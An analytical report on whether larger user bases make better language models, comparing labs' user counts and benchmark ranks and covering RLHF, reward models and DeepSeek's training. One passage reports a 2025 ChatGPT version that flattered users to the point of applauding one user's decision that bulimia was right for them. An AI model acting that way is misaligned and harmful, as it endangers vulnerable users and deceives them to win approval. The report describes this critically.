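# User base size and model capability across AI developers

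## Why more users might make a better model, and how users and capability are counted

The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, rank differently by number of users than by how capable their models are. Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, has the largest audience. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said on Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that 3.6 billion people used at least one of its apps each day. Two weeks earlier, Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up with no audience on that scale, had released a model called Kimi K3. It scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many tests, while Meta's new Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51, according to Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

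That is a snapshot, and a newer Meta model stood near the top by September. Still, it seems to conflict with a common belief in the industry that users supply data, data improves the model, and the better model draws more users. Investors call this cycle a data flywheel, and a plainer name is the data feedback loop. If the loop is strong, a start-up should not be able to pass a company with billions of customers, even briefly.

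### How use could feed back into a model

A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, which are words or pieces of words, based on the text so far. It writes a whole answer by repeating this step, as Nathan Lambert (2026) explains in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*. Developers begin with pre-training, in which they adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts a large body of text well. Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score may come from human judgement, or it may be a verifiable reward, which a program computes by checking, for example, whether code passes its tests.

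Interaction data are the records of what users ask, what the model does, and what users then accept, edit, repeat or reject. These records could reach the next model through four channels. All four require a developer to collect the records, filter them and train a new version, because today's chatbots do not learn from each conversation as it happens.

The simplest way to use conversations to improve a model is to train on their text. Jeroen Van Hautte (2024), in *The race for human-AI interaction usage data is on*, argued that the leading labs had already used most of the suitable public text, which made conversations with models the obvious next source. But the model wrote half of every conversation, and much of the other half consists of questions, which show what people want to know but seldom contain the answers.

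Ratings and choices carry more information per word. Suppose a chatbot shows two answers, A and B, and the user picks A. The developer collects many such pairs and fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a number r. The usual assumption is that

P(user prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two answers with equal scores from the reward model are equally likely to be preferred, while an answer that scores 1 point higher than another is preferred about 73% of the time. Reinforcement learning then trains the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers use preference data as a stand-in because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

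User approval can be a misleading measure of a model's quality. In 2025 OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users so much that it applauded one who had decided that bulimia was right for them. ChinaTalk's *The AI Attention War* records the podcast host Jordan Schneider asking Lambert which signals from data and user testing could have led the company there. Whatever the cause in that case, training on user approval carries this risk because approval measures what users liked, and training on more approval of the wrong kind makes a model worse.

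Task records come mainly from coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps to complete a software task. For example, a programmer describes a bug, the agent edits some files and runs the tests, and the programmer then keeps the change, rewrites part of it or gives up. The record gives the AI developer a real problem and a sign of whether the attempt succeeded. If the code and its tests are also available, the developer can recreate the problem in a closed environment and train a new model on it, using the tests as a verifiable reward.

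The value of users' problems depends on whether labs can get equally good ones elsewhere. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself. If models can similarly set themselves problems at the edge of their ability and check the answers, users' problems become much less valuable. If they can't, *which* users a lab has may matter more than how many. People with the hardest problems tend to choose the strongest model, so a small lab with the best released model might collect more instructive records than a large lab with a weaker one.

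Researchers can also learn what to fix from how people use a model, even if no user's words enter the training data. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give several examples of faults that testing missed. Microsoft's early Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected conversations to last more than a handful of turns. A tool for predicting sepsis looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Wide use exposes such faults quickly. But a fault that appears once in ten thousand conversations will show up about a hundred times in a million, and the next hundred million conversations will add little to what researchers know about it. This channel probably needs the fewest users of the four.

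### Money as a separate route

Users can also improve a model without supplying any data, because the revenue they bring in pays for computing power used in training. If a lab's models improve as its user base grows, the improvement may come from user data or from revenue, and the growth alone is not enough to tell which.

The financial route from users to capability is looser than the data route, because the money can come from any source. A start-up with rich backers can buy the same chips as a company with many users, even if it has hardly any itself. Meta took $59.4 billion in advertising revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and spent $31.1 billion on servers, data centres and other capital items. The advertising money came mostly from showing ads to people on Instagram and Facebook, whether or not they used Meta's assistant. By contrast, the technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *How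 will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026), described OpenAI as raising outside capital because it had no older business to draw on, and put the share of ChatGPT users who pay at only 5%.

AI labs can also buy data. Will DePue, a former OpenAI engineer quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Salience of Data*, estimates that they already pay outside vendors roughly $7 billion a year for it. A lab with few users can hire programmers, doctors and lawyers to write the kinds of problems that another lab gets from its users for free.

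### Who expects a strong loop, and who doubts it

Zuckerberg has repeatedly argued that having more users helps an AI developer. In January 2025, he said that more people used Meta AI than any other assistant, and that a service of that scale usually develops "a durable long-term advantage" (Fortune, 2025). In July 2026, he described how usage data feeds back into the models that improve the products (PYMNTS, *Zuckerberg Says Billions Will Rely on Personal AI Agents*). He is not a neutral source, since distribution is the one thing Meta has more of than any other developer.

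Van Hautte, who co-founded the software company TechWolf, had no such stake when he made the same forecast in April 2024. He based it on web search, where he argued that Google first took the lead with a clever ranking algorithm and then kept it by learning from what its users clicked. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had testified that Bing was worse because of data. Van Hautte expected AI providers with user data to move ahead of the others during the rest of 2024, and he named OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Meta as the likely winners. He also conceded that no company had yet made good use of this feedback loop. His forecast has held up poorly. By July 2026 six labs had a model above 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, up from two in early June, and Moonshot's was third overall.

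The argument is more specific for coding, and harder to dismiss. MBI Deep Dives, an investment newsletter, relays a version that was circulating at a machine-learning conference in July 2026. It holds that Anthropic's Claude Code was the first coding agent to attract a mass of users, that those users produced more real coding data than any rival had, and that the data improved the agent, which attracted still more users. On this view, the AI company xAI bought the code editor Cursor largely to get a comparable supply of data. MBI Deep Dives considers data the most plausible source of a lasting lead, because the big labs can all obtain similar chips and staff. But it dates Claude Code's real success to December 2025, which made the supposed feedback loop about seven months old at the time of writing, and it judges that rivals still had time to respond. The argument is also second-hand, and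 although it fits the order of events, it doesn't measure how much any model gained from its users.

Practitioners often say that data decides everything, but this supports the loop only if the data that matters comes from a large user base. James Betker, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote in 2023 that models trained for long enough on the same dataset end up at the same point, whatever their design. DePue believes that the industry is moving from a shortage of computing power to a shortage of data, and expects labs to license private archives and pay human experts for new material. All of this could be true even if a billion casual chats added little.

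Evans doubts that more users give a developer much of an advantage in model quality. He sees about half a dozen organisations with nearly equal models, overtaking each other every few weeks, and no mechanism that would give one of them a lead the others could never close. He allows that usage data "might be an advantage" but asks how large it can be when most people use ChatGPT so lightly. He also notes that Anthropic's models regularly top the benchmarks although consumer awareness of them is close to zero. When he wrote, he counted Meta among the companies that had fallen behind. Meta recovered over the following months, which fits his view that a laggard can catch up with money and effort. Continuous learning, in which models improve directly from each use, would change his mind. It would remove the lag between collecting records and training a new version, so a bigger audience might mean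 a faster-improving model.

Zuckerberg and Van Hautte both offer personalisation as a fallback argument. Even if usage data improved the underlying model only slightly, an assistant that remembers a user's past requests would serve that user better than a rival could. This may well keep customers loyal. Evans calls it stickiness and distinguishes it from a network effect, in which each new user makes the product better for everyone else. Remembering one person's diet doesn't improve the assistant for other users or raise its score on a physics test.

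### Counting users

Weekly active users are the people who used a product at least once in the past week, and monthly active users are those who used it in the past month. If 100 people open an assistant every day and another 300 open it once every four weeks, its monthly count is 400. Only about 75 of the occasional users open it in any one week, so its weekly count is about 175. A company that reports monthly users will therefore look more than twice the size of an identical company that reports weekly users.

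User counts also depend on who does the counting. Companies have complete logs of their own products, but they choose what counts as a user and when to publish. One company may count accounts and another devices, and an assistant built into a search box may count anyone who uses the box. Outside firms track a sample, or panel, of people or devices and scale up the result. Panels are better for comparing products because they apply one method to all of them. However, they tend to miss use inside other apps, use on corporate accounts, and software that calls a model directly without a chatbot. That last omission understates the user base of labs that sell mostly to programmers and businesses.

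Even a perfect count of users would not measure the data that a lab can learn from. For example, the 3.6 billion daily users in Meta's July 2026 call are users of its apps, the people to whom it can show an AI product. For use of the assistant itself, Zuckerberg gave only a growth rate. He said that 60% more people interacted with Meta AI each day after the company rebuilt it around Muse Spark, but he did not give the starting number. Some of that use can never become training data, because Meta had just introduced an incognito mode for conversations that, in his words, "even Meta can't see".

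People vary widely in how much they use AI. According to Evans, OpenAI had 800 to 900 million weekly users in early 2026, yet 80% of users had sent fewer than 1,000 messages in all of 2025, an average of under three a day. Narayanan and Kapoor, who stress that adoption means use rather than availability, make the same point about work. They cite a survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, although it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

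Usage records can also end up with a company other than the model's developer. When a programmer uses Claude through Cursor, Cursor keeps records of that use, and xAI later acquired Cursor's dataset. Business customers may forbid training on their material, and privacy law may rule out using medical conversations at all. A reported user count is therefore a loose upper limit on usable data, and two companies with equal counts may hold very different amounts.

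### Scoring models

Two composite indexes supply most of the rankings of models. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. It solves an awkward problem: no test stays useful for long, because models soon get nearly everything right, so an old model and a new one have often never sat the same test. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the statistics behind school examinations. They give each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

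score = σ(α × (C − D)).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score climbs from there. A computer searches for the values that best reproduce all the known results, which are 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through a chain of other models with overlapping benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 by convention. Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model, and a model's score on the scale may shift a little as new results arrive.

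Ho and colleagues admit that giving each model a single capability score is a simplification. Claude models did better than their overall score predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and worse on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. If user data helps mainly in coding, a general index will understate the effect. Epoch AI adds that developers can tune models to do well on known benchmarks, and sees some evidence that makers of freely downloadable models do so more aggressively. Moonshot and DeepSeek are among those makers, so they may rank somewhat higher than their models' capability warrants.

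Ranks also make the top models look further apart than they are. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, while the ten best models lay within about 0.2 units of each other, so roughly four months of progress separated first place from tenth.

For its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis chooses the tests, runs them under the same conditions for every model and averages the results with fixed weights. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists nine evaluations in the current version, 5.0.1, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each making up a quarter of the total. Most of the material is English text, so skill in other languages barely affects the score, although a company with users worldwide might be expected to gain that skill from them.

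Artificial Analysis often changes its tests. In September 2026 it dropped a science test that the best models had mastered and gave more weight to private questions, which developers cannot train on (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Scores fall when the tests get harder. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026) and 51 a month later, under version 4.3. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 59 in July to 47 in September. Comparing raw scores across those months can therefore be misleading. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 scored 51 in July and its successor, Muse Spark 1.3, scored 48 in September, but Meta went from eight points behind GPT-5.6 Sol to one point ahead of it.

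This is why comparisons over time use capability rank, a lab's position when labs are ordered by the score of their best released model. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka (2026) warns that differences between scores from different versions may reflect changes in the tests as well as in the models. Ranks are safer, but changes to the tests can still affect them. In the minor August update, which mostly replaced the software that grades answers, most models' scores moved by less than a point, but Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7. The choice of index matters relatively little. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) compares the ECI with an index built from different benchmarks and finds a rank correlation of 0.97 across 118 model versions, where 1 would mean an identical order.

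### What depends on the answer

If models need wide use in order to improve, the pace of adoption limits how capable they can become. Society would get some warning, because no system could become much more capable before many people had used it. The companies with the most users would also be very hard to displace. If wide use is unnecessary, a lab could build a far stronger model than anyone outside has tried, and user numbers would be a poor guide to which lab is close to doing so.

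The best-known argument for a limit of this kind comes from Narayanan and Kapoor. Narayanan summarised it in his slides for a 2025 World Bank conference as "Adoption puts a speed limit on innovation". Their example is the self-driving car. Better software let cars drive in more realistic conditions, which produced better data, which improved the software. Safety restricted how much each round of driving could expand on the last, so this took over two decades, while AlphaZero completed a similar cycle in hours. They expect comparable delays wherever errors have serious consequences. Much of an organisation's knowledge is unwritten, so the learning may have to happen separately in each industry, or even in each firm.

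The two authors use "innovation" to mean making useful products and "invention" to mean progress in the underlying methods. They say that benchmarks measure methods, and that their case for slow economic effects would stand even if methods improved arbitrarily fast. A lab with few users and a top benchmark score therefore does not refute them. Such a lab does count against a bolder claim that readers might draw from the same slides, that learning from the internet is over and AI must now learn by doing, if "doing" means serving the public.

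More users need not mean a better model. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote in September 2026 that the company's Astra model "was probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". It made his team so much more productive that they moved some plans forward by six months. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) cites this alongside OpenAI's own figure that, by mid-August, its research staff were using 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every human working day. Sottiaux was promoting a product, and a more productive team is not the same as a better model. But a few thousand employees who give a model hard problems all day may supply much of what a lab could learn from use, long before the model's public release.

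## User counts and capability ranks compared at fixed dates

If public use makes models better, the labs with the most users should usually have the best models. The simplest check is to rank the same labs by users and by capability, using figures from the same date, and see how closely the rankings agree.

The capability ranks in the table below come from Epoch AI's ECI data of 1 September 2026 and Artificial Analysis's ranking of labs, published on 4 September. The user counts come from The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* and International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026). Both articles collect company announcements and estimates from Sensor Tower and Similarweb, two firms that track panels of users. SpaceXAI is the newer name of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, and Z.AI is a Chinese lab also known as Zhipu AI.

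| Lab | January 2025 (capability only) | Mid-2025 | Early September 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ECI 1st | ECI 1st | AA 2nd, ECI 2nd; 1bn weekly (company, August) | AA 2nd; 1.2bn weekly (company) |
| Google | ECI 3rd | ECI 2nd; about 400m monthly (company, May) | AA 7th, ECI 4th; over 1bn monthly (company, August) | August count |
| Meta | ECI 8th | ECI 8th; 1bn monthly (company, May) | AA 3rd, ECI 8th; **stale:** May 2025 count | **stale:** May 2025 count |
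| Anthropic | ECI 4th | ECI 3rd; 9m monthly, phone app only (Similarweb, August) | AA 1st, ECI 1st; 245m monthly (Sensor Tower, May); 157m, phone app only (Similarweb, August) | 11.7% of chatbot web visits (Similarweb, October) |
| SpaceXAI | ECI 7th | ECI 5th | AA 4th, ECI 6th; 117m monthly (company filing, March) | **stale:** March count |
| Moonshot | – | – | AA 5th, ECI 3rd | – |
| Z.AI | – | – | AA 6th, ECI 9th | – |
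| DeepSeek | ECI 2nd | ECI 4th | ECI 7th | – |
| Alibaba | ECI 5th | ECI 6th | ECI 5th | – |

*AA is the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. ECI ranks cover every lab in Epoch AI's data, including some that the table leaves out.*

The user counts are not all measured the same way. OpenAI reports weekly users, so its one billion in August 2026 represents a larger audience than Google's one billion monthly users that month. Meta has not published a total for Meta AI since May 2025. SpaceXAI's figure comes from SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company doesn't explain how it counts people who use Grok inside the social network X. Anthropic doesn't publish a user total, so its entries are outside estimates.

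Companies' own figures can also be much higher than panel estimates. In May 2026 Google announced 900 million monthly users for Gemini, while Sensor Tower estimated 662 million. Sensor Tower's estimate for ChatGPT was about 1.1 billion.

### The rank correlation on 4 September 2026

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two orderings agree. It is 1 when they match exactly, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. For each lab, take the difference d between its two ranks, square it, and add up the squares. With n labs,

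ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n × (n² − 1)).

Artificial Analysis ranked seven labs by model capability on 4 September. The most likely order of the same seven by number of users is OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic, SpaceXAI, Moonshot and Z.AI.

| Lab | Capability rank | User rank | d | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 4 | −3 | 9 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Meta | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| SpaceXAI | 4 | 5 | −1 | 1 |
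| Moonshot | 5 | 6 | −1 | 1 |
| Z.AI | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| Google | 7 | 2 | 5 | 25 |

The squared rank differences add up to 38, with Google contributing 25. This gives ρ = 1 − 228/336, or about 0.32, a weak positive correlation. If user counts and capability were unrelated, a coefficient at least this high would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time. With only seven labs, the coefficient has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the usual 5% level.

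Parts of the user order are guesswork. Google ranks above Meta based on a comparison of an August 2026 count with one from May 2025. If Meta AI had kept its billion users, the two would have about the same number, and Zuckerberg's report of 60% growth in daily use suggests that it gained users. Putting Meta second and Google third raises the coefficient from 0.32 to 0.46. Moonshot and Z.AI are at the bottom because neither is known to have an audience near Grok's, and the published counts don't show which of them has more users. Swapping those two lowers the coefficient from 0.32 to 0.29. Neither change brings it near the threshold.

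### One release can change the answer

Google's last place in September was unusual. In February 2026 it had led the same index with 57 points, against 53 for Anthropic and 51 for OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. The research company FutureSearch noted that Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro both took first place at launch. By the summer, rivals had released so many stronger models that Google's best was outside the top 15, roughly 15 points behind the leaders.

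Google released Gemini 4 Carbon in October 2026 and returned to first place. If the other six labs kept their September order and each moved down one place, the squared differences add up to 10 and ρ = 1 − 60/336, or about 0.82, which is above the threshold. A test run in September would have shown no convincing link between users and capability, while one run in October would have shown a statistically significant link, even though the ranking by users was the same in both months.

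The result was different again in July. On 17 July, just after Kimi K3 came out, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second, Moonshot third and SpaceXAI fourth, with Meta and Z.AI tied behind them. Google, which had no model scoring above 50, was last. With the same user order, and the tied labs each given the average of their places, the coefficient is 0.04. Within about three months, the coefficient had ranged from almost nothing to what looked like strong evidence.

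By 17 November, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra second. If Google was first and Anthropic third, with the other four labs in their September order, the coefficient was 0.93. If Anthropic was first and Google third, it was 0.79, right at the threshold.

Picking the highest or lowest of these numbers would be a mistake, because ranks on any single date depend mostly on which lab released a model last. A lab's users accumulate over years, while its rank can jump several places in a day and then slip for months as rivals release new models.

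### Repeating the test with the ECI

In Epoch AI's data for early September, the same seven labs rank in a rather different order. Anthropic and OpenAI are again first and second, followed by Moonshot, Google, SpaceXAI, Meta and Z.AI. The squared rank differences add up to 32, which gives a coefficient of 0.43.

Google and Meta account for most of the disagreement between the indexes. Meta's ranks differ partly because Epoch AI's ECI data stops at Muse Spark 1.2, while the September ranking on the Artificial Analysis index includes Muse Spark 1.3. The ECI data also lacks Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, the newest models from the two leading labs. The indexes already disagreed about Google in February, when Gemini 3.1 Pro led the Artificial Analysis index by four points but Google ranked third among labs on the ECI, less than two points behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

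The seven labs' ranks on the two indexes correlate at only 0.57 in early September. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* found a correlation of 0.97 between the ECI and another index, but across 118 models that ranged from weak to excellent. Ordering seven labs that are all near the top is much harder than telling weak models from excellent ones, which any sensible test can do.

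Epoch AI publishes a 90% interval for nearly every score, which shows how hard. The four labs from third to sixth place have central scores within 2.2 points of each other:

| Lab and best model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Moonshot, Kimi K3 | 157.3 | 154.7–159.7 |
| Google, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 | 155.2–159.6 |
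| SpaceXAI, Grok 4.6 | 156.2 | 154.5–158.3 |
| Meta, Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 | 153.4–157.8 |
| Z.AI, GLM-5.2 | 152.0 | 150.2–154.0 |

The frontier has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 2.2 points is less than two months of progress. The intervals for the middle four labs all overlap, as do those for the top two. If the labs within each group could be in any order, the coefficient could range from 0.29 to 0.89. Not all of these orders are equally likely, but the data are consistent with either a weak relation or a strong one.

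The Artificial Analysis index has the same problem with close scores. On 9 September, after changing its tests again, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a tie between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. According to the newsletter The Code, both scored 53, and Z.AI's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 tied at 44. If SpaceXAI and Google kept their places, these ties raise the September coefficient from 0.32 to 0.36.

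Changing the tests can also widen the gap between models that have not changed. Kimi K3 was three points behind Claude Fable 5 in July and six behind in September. The later version of the tests gave more weight to private questions, so the wider gap may be more accurate. Individual tests can also rank models differently. On simulated office tasks across business apps, Artificial Analysis ranked OpenAI's best model first, SpaceXAI's second and Z.AI's third.

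Meta's position in mid-2025 is much less sensitive to such errors. Meta AI had just passed a billion monthly users, and Llama 4 Maverick, Meta's best model, had an ECI of 133.0 with an upper limit of 135.0. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI and Alibaba each had a model whose lower limit was above 135.0. Meta was 14.5 points behind OpenAI, or about a year at the usual pace. Whatever a billion users contributed, they did not keep Meta near the frontier, and this is firmer evidence than any of the coefficients.

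### Repeating it with panel estimates

In Sensor Tower's panel estimates for May 2026, ChatGPT ranked first, Gemini second and Claude third, with 245 million monthly users. Published estimates from the same panel are available only for those three products.

Of these three labs, Anthropic ranked first, OpenAI second and Google third on both capability indexes in early September. The coefficient was −0.5, so it had changed from positive to negative. It stayed at −0.5 when Google moved to first place in October, because Anthropic's capability rank moved one place closer to its user rank while OpenAI's moved one place further away. The negative sign is very weak evidence, however, because three labs can be ranked in only six orders and even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in six.

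Filling in the missing labs with the companies' own counts moves Meta above Google, because it puts Gemini at 662 million and leaves Meta AI at its self-reported billion. Mixing the two kinds of count mostly lowers the rank of whichever company a panel measured. The change raises the coefficient from 0.32 to 0.46 on the Artificial Analysis order and lowers it from 0.43 to 0.36 on the ECI.

Web visits are another measure, and they may better reflect how much training data a developer gets, because someone who visits every day leaves more data than someone who visits once a month. According to Similarweb figures reported by International Business Times, Claude's share of worldwide visits to AI chatbots rose from under 2% to 11.7% in the year to October 2026, while Gemini had about 25%. In the United States, Claude had 14.8% and Gemini 16.5%. Visits leave out coding agents that run in a programmer's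 own tools, where a single user can produce many times the data of a casual chat.

### The labs missing from the comparison

All seven labs are in the September list because each had one of the world's best models. Hundreds of other organisations have trained language models, and most have few users and weak models. Including them would make user counts and capability appear correlated.

The effect can be large. Suppose five more labs joined the September list and took the bottom five places in both rankings, in the same order. The squared rank differences would still total 38, but n would rise from 7 to 12, and the coefficient would rise from 0.32 to 0.87. Even if the five newcomers were in random order among themselves, the coefficient would average 0.80. The French company Mistral and the chipmaker NVIDIA are plausible candidates. In Epoch AI's data, their best models score about 143,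 nearly 20 points below the leader, and neither company has a chatbot with an audience near ChatGPT's.

Adding a company with many users and a weak model lowers the coefficient instead. Microsoft includes an assistant in Windows and Office, but its best model in Epoch AI's data is Phi-4, from December 2024, which scores 131. If a company like this joined the September list, ranked third for users and last for capability, the coefficient would fall to 0.05. However, Microsoft's assistant has largely relied on OpenAI's models, so it is debatable whether its users should count as Microsoft's or OpenAI's.

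Selection bias also distorts these comparisons. A company with a billion users will appear in most comparisons of AI labs even if its model is mediocre, while a start-up with hardly any users appears only if its model is excellent. The small labs being compared will therefore tend to have good models, even if size and quality are unrelated across the industry. Moonshot's third place in July shows that a lab can get near the top without a huge audience, but it doesn't show how often such labs succeed, because the ones that failed are not on the list.

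### What a correlation could and could not show

Even if a better list and better counts produced a reliable coefficient of 0.8, it could have several causes. User data might improve the models. People also choose assistants because they are good, which would produce the same pattern even if user data had no effect. Money could produce it too, if rich companies can afford both advertising and computing power.

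At the end of August 2025, Anthropic ranked fifth on the ECI, and Similarweb put Claude's phone app at 9 million monthly users. A year later, Anthropic ranked first and the app had 157 million. Data from the additional users may have improved the models, better models may have attracted the users, or both. Comparing only these two dates can't distinguish between these explanations.

A low or negative coefficient would be no easier to interpret. User data might help every lab that has it, while labs with fewer users compensate by buying data, hiring better researchers or spending more on each model. User data would then be valuable even though labs with more users did not rank higher.

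A lab needs time to collect records from its users and train on them, so it is better to compare current capability with earlier user counts. The available data allow a rough comparison for five labs. Meta AI and ChatGPT had the most users in mid-2025, assuming ChatGPT was already ahead of Gemini, as it has been in later counts. Gemini was third, and Grok and Claude were far behind. Depending on the order within the top pair and within the bottom pair, the rank correlation with capability in September 2026 is between −0.2 and 0.2 on the Artificial Analysis index and between −0.6 and 0 on the ECI. A large user base in 2025 did not predict a high capability rank a year later. With five labs, however, only identical or exactly reversed rankings would be significant at the 5% level, so this test could miss a large real effect.

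## Labs that neared the top with few users: DeepSeek, Moonshot and Anthropic

Ranking many labs on one date can't show whether having more users improves a lab's models, because good models also attract users. The history of a single lab at least shows which came first. A lab that reached the frontier before it had many users didn't get there because of them. And if having more users does improve models, a lab that suddenly gains tens of millions of them should see some benefit in its later models. DeepSeek's history allows both tests, because few people used its chatbot before January 2025, and within weeks it had one of the largest audiences in the world.

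### DeepSeek before its audience arrived

On 9 November 2024, DeepSeek's website had 88,200 visits and ChatGPT's had 100.4 million, according to Similarweb figures in TechRadar's *Exponential growth but for how long*. DeepSeek released its V3 model in late December, and its website passed a million daily visits on 29 December. The company had no phone app until about 10 January 2025.

Most of V3's training was ordinary pre-training. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives figures of 14.8 trillion tokens and a total of 2.788 million hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At a rental price of $2 an hour, that comes to about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and trial runs. Post-training took only 5,000 of those hours and used 1.5 million worked examples. An unreleased version of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 wrote the answers in maths, coding and logic, while an older DeepSeek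 chatbot wrote the creative and factual answers, which human annotators then checked. The report doesn't give the origin of every question, so some may have come from users.

R1 followed on 20 January 2025. Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe how they first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone. For each question, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked the final result of each one, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

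A = (r − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training made answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all are wrong, no answer differs from the mean and the model learns nothing about correctness from that question. Questions are therefore useful only if the model solves them sometimes but not always, whether or not a customer asked them.

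R1-Zero's training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of about 5.3 million checked attempts. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The feedback came from answer keys and software tests rather than users.

Guo and colleagues used about 80,000 reasoning problems for reinforcement learning: 26,000 from maths exams and contests, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, 17,000 programming contest problems and 15,000 logic puzzles. They also used 8,000 bug repairs from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Those bugs came from people using software, but the software was made by others and the reports were public.

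DeepSeek did use some data from its own users. To make the finished R1 more helpful, Guo and colleagues trained a reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers to general questions. The questions came from public datasets and from users who had agreed to share their data. They used DeepSeek's V3 model, rather than users, to judge which answer in each pair was better. Even a small chatbot has enough users to supply questions at this scale. DeepSeek's site averaged about 300,000 visits a day in December 2024, according to Similarweb's *DeepSeek Explodes on the AI Scene, Challenging ChatGPT*. If one visit in ten had produced a usable question, the site would have collected 66,000 in just over two days.

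The effect of this preference data was also narrow. DeepSeek used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in R1's final round of reinforcement learning. That round raised R1's score on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of which answers a judge prefers, from 62.1 to 87.6, but raised its AIME accuracy only from 78.1% to 79.8%. The round included other training too, so the preference data may not account for all of the AlpacaEval gain. More preference data would not necessarily have helped, because when the researchers trained for longer on the reward model's scores, those scores kept rising while performance on programming contests fell.

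R1 came close to o1, OpenAI's reasoning model, on contest maths and software repair but was further behind on factual recall:

| Test | DeepSeek R1 | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest maths) | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider Polyglot (code editing) | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA (factual recall) | 30.1% | 47.0% |

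*DeepSeek ran its own model and took o1's scores from OpenAI's published results.*

R1 was also close to the top on independent scores. Epoch AI gave it 139.3 on the ECI, compared with 141.0 for o3-mini, which OpenAI released eleven days later. The two models' 90% intervals overlap. DeepSeek then ranked second among all labs, and it did not need a large audience of its own to get that far.

### What the new audience did for DeepSeek

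On 24 January 2025, four days after R1's release, DeepSeek's site had 6.2 million visits, about 70 times its November figure. By 9 February, people had downloaded the app 110 million times and weekly users had peaked at 97 million, according to data from the Chinese research firm QuestMobile reported in Asia Business Daily's *Chinese DeepSeek surpasses 110 million cumulative downloads within one month of launch*. In the second quarter of 2025, DeepSeek had 170 million monthly users in mainland China, more than any other assistant (Tech Edition, 2025).

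Trackers disagree about how quickly DeepSeek's user base caught up with its rivals'. KrASIA's *DeepSeek hit 33.7 million users in January* puts DeepSeek's average at 22.2 million daily users that month, 42% of ChatGPT's. Similarweb, using only the first few days of app data, estimated that ChatGPT's app had roughly 50 times as many daily users as DeepSeek's. On either estimate, DeepSeek had gained many conversations to learn from.

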